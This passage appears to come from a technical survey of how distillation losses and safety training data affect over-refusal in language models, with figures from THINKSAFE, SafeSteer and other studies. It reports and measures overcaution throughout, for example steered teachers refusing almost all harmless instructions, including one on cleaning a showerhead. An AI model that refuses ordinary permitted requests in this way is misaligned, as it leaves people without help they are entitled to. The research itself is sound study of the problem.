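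Fu and colleagues suggest that forward KL suppresses harmful answers more aggressively because it covers everything the teacher does, while reverse KL better preserves helpful behaviour. That would explain why forward KL refused more than reverse KL, but not why the mixture had less over-refusal and more harmful answers than either. Chance could account for some of this, because they trained each version with only one random seed. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the mixture refused about 13 and forward KL about 25. They also picked each version's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks reported in the table. The experiment is the most direct evidence available on divergence and over-refusal, but it covers only one small model.

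The three losses differed by only three percentage points on WildBenign, and other choices in the same project had larger effects. In a separate set of runs with 96 harmful training prompts, the student refused 0.3% of WildBenign prompts when the teacher had a weak instruction to refuse and 23.5% when it had the strongest one. Fu and colleagues report no increase in over-refusal with stronger instructions, which doesn't fit these figures. With the strongest instruction, the refusal rate had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across runs with 96 to 960 harmless prompts.

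### A student that avoids its teacher's over-refusal

*SafeSteer* used steered models as teachers. To build each one, Li and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal, then added that direction to the activity at every token. These teachers refused 96.5% to 100% of 805 harmless instructions. One refused to explain how to clean a showerhead, citing possible harm to the user's health and the environment.

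Students of these teachers refused only 1.2% to 4.0% of the same instructions, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before training. They trained on 100 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, so they were not trained to match the teacher's refusals of ordinary requests. The loss was reverse KL, computed over only 50 tokens that the teacher used much more than the original model did, including "Sorry" and "illegal".

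Shortening the sum this way changes where the loss is lowest. Each of the 50 tokens contributes q log(q/p), which is lowest when the student's probability q is p/e, or about 37% of the teacher's probability p. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the shortened loss is lowest when the student gives it 0.33. Ordinary reverse KL is lowest at 0.9, because it also includes the tokens that lose probability when "Sorry" gains it. The students' restraint could therefore come partly from the shortened sum, though they trained so briefly that they may not have got near this limit.

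The low refusal rates need context because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model learned little from its teacher, with the success rate of harmful requests falling only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The two Qwen models became clearly safer, but their refusal rates on harmless instructions nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.0% and from 1.4% to 2.7%. Those instructions were mostly everyday requests, which are easier than the harmless prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

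Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL suits refusal because it leads the student towards a single, explicit way of refusing. They also trained a version with forward KL, which scored lower on mathematics and programming, but they report no refusal rates for it, so the experiment doesn't show that reverse KL kept over-refusal low.

### Safety data from the student or from another model

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have a model write its own safety training data. The model receives each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse, and each harmless prompt without one. A separate classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model then trains on the rest by cross-entropy, without the instruction. Lee and colleagues compared this with several other methods, including these three:

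- DirectRefusal uses 1,000 refusals, each with the same fixed passage of reasoning before it.
- STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples with reasoning from a larger model.
- SafeChain uses 40,000 examples written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

All of them fit a model to example answers, yet they led to very different refusal rates.

| Training data | XSTest refusals, Qwen3-0.6B | HarmBench harmful answers, Qwen3-0.6B | XSTest refusals, Qwen3-8B | HarmBench harmful answers, Qwen3-8B |
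|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 68.4% | 0.4% | 35.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 83.6% | 43.9% | 37.6% | 24.4% |
| STAR-1 | 22.4% | 56.6% | 6.8% | 24.4% |
| SafeChain | 0.0% | 58.6% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 6.4% | 40.4% | 1.2% | 9.1% |

These methods also differ in the number of examples and passes over the data. The fairest comparison is between SafeChain and ThinkSafe, which use the same prompts and number of passes. In that comparison, self-generated answers made the models much safer but didn't reduce over-refusal, which was already low with SafeChain.

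Lee and colleagues explain part of ThinkSafe's success with a theorem about KL. Among distributions that contain only answers the classifier accepts, the closest in KL to the original model's distribution is the original restricted to those answers and rescaled to sum to one. If the classifier accepts a share α of the model's answers to a prompt, the total variation distance between these two distributions is 1 − α. The classifier rejected about 1% of the smallest Qwen3 model's answers to harmless prompts, so filtering could raise the refusal rate in that part of the data by at most about one percentage point. Any larger rise after training would need another source, such as the refusals of harmful prompts. The theorem uses KL to measure how far the training answers depart from the model's existing behaviour, and doesn't compare losses for learning from those answers.

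Training with reverse KL on the student's own text, using a teacher that was given the refusal instruction, produced a combined score for harmful answers and over-refusal of 28.9%, close to ThinkSafe's 29.7% (lower is better). Training took 37 hours, compared with about 3 for ThinkSafe. The two methods differ in the source of the text as well as the divergence, and the combined score doesn't show whether over-refusal differed.

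Fu and colleagues compared their method with a reproduction of ThinkSafe. Their method refused fewer WildBenign prompts with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (7.6% against 24.4%) but more with the 1.7-billion-parameter one (20.8% against 7.6%). The methods differ in divergence, text source and the teacher's instructions for harmless prompts, so the results can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

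### Harmless features that trigger refusals

A harmful request contains harmless parts too. A request for a fake testimonial, for example, might begin with "Can you help me make a video?" Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that fine-tuning links these harmless parts to refusal. They used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts so that only the harmless content remained. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally.

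An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without safety restrictions refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary instructions, with four times the weight of the refusals, it still refused 71%. That rate fell to 45% for versions that kept less of the original wording and detail, which supports the idea that similarity to the harmful prompts caused the refusals.

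Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training examples, using the same loss for both. One had about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the other had 248 examples based on the rewritten prompts.

| Llama 3 model | School mathematics refusals | OR-Bench hard refusals | SORRY-Bench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| With Alpaca examples | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
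| With 248 matched examples | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples almost eliminated refusals of mathematics problems and substantially reduced those on OR-Bench, but made the model somewhat less safe. The model still refused far more OR-Bench prompts than it did originally. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which could misclassify some answers.

The matched examples also reduced refusals on OR-Bench under a quite different training objective, reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty. The refusal rate was 98.5% with Alpaca and 57.1% with the matched examples.

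### Which harmless examples help

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, looked for jailbreak prompts that sometimes worked on a model, then fine-tuned it on its own safe answers to them. Two Llama 3 models refused 14% to 22% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks before this fine-tuning, and 74% to 94% after it. Training on the model's own text therefore doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself.

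Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised these rates by at most 10 percentage points, so the jailbreak prompts caused most of the increase. Alternating the jailbreak prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style reduced refusals to 30–51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 52–72% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The jailbreak success rate rose by two to six points.

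The choice of harmful prompts also affected over-refusal. With the alternating data, the larger model refused 49% of one set of jailbreak-like harmless prompts after training on the most effective jailbreaks, compared with 30% after training on a random selection. But training on the most effective jailbreaks also lowered the jailbreak success rate, to 5.1% compared with 7.9% for the random selection.

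Adding harmless prompts that sound harmful to the training data doesn't always reduce over-refusal. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, adding 250 of them lowered OR-Bench refusals from 66% to 47% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but refusals stayed at 41% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The paper also used the same 250 prompts in an extra training stage before safety fine-tuning, which pushed apart the models' internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless but harmful-sounding ones. Refusals then fell to 29% for Qwen and 15% for Llama, with little change in safety. Safety fine-tuning used cross-entropy throughout, so the improvement came from helping the models tell the prompts apart.

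### Declining for lack of knowledge

Like a safety refusal, "I don't know" is a generic response, since the same words fit any question the model can't answer. The share of such answers in the training data affects how often the model gives them, and the effect depends on the divergence.

Suppose a model can't distinguish a group of birthday questions, and a developer wants it to learn from a teacher that answers some with "I don't know" and the rest with the right dates. The teacher is nearly certain of its chosen answer each time and gives every alternative a probability of one in a million. With 365 equally common dates, the best students behave as follows:

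| Questions the teacher declines | Forward-KL student declines | Reverse-KL student declines |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 70% | 70% | 98% |

A model trained with forward KL copies the teacher's average refusal rate, while reverse KL makes low rates lower and high rates higher. For a question that asks for a date, this happens because the many possible dates together are more probable than the single sentence "I don't know" when the teacher rarely refuses, but less probable when it refuses often.

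The developer also has to pair "I don't know" with the right questions in the training data. When Kang, Wallace and colleagues paired it with random questions instead of unfamiliar ones, the model also gave that response to questions it could have answered correctly, which is a kind of over-refusal.

With reinforcement learning, the reward sets the point at which declining becomes worthwhile. If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses W and declining earns A, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds

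(A + W)/(R + W)

With the rewards that Kang and colleagues used (R = 2 and W = 3), the threshold was 60% when models lost no points for declining and zero when they lost 3. This fits their finding that models abstained on unfamiliar questions in the first case and guessed in the second.

A KL penalty makes the switch between guessing and declining less sharp. Suppose the reference model declines 1% of the time, declining scores zero, and a random guess loses 1.75 points on average. The best model under a reverse-KL penalty of strength τ multiplies the odds of declining by exp(1.75/τ). It declines only 5.5% of the time when τ = 1, but nearly always when τ = 0.1. A strong penalty can therefore keep a model guessing even when declining would score higher on average.
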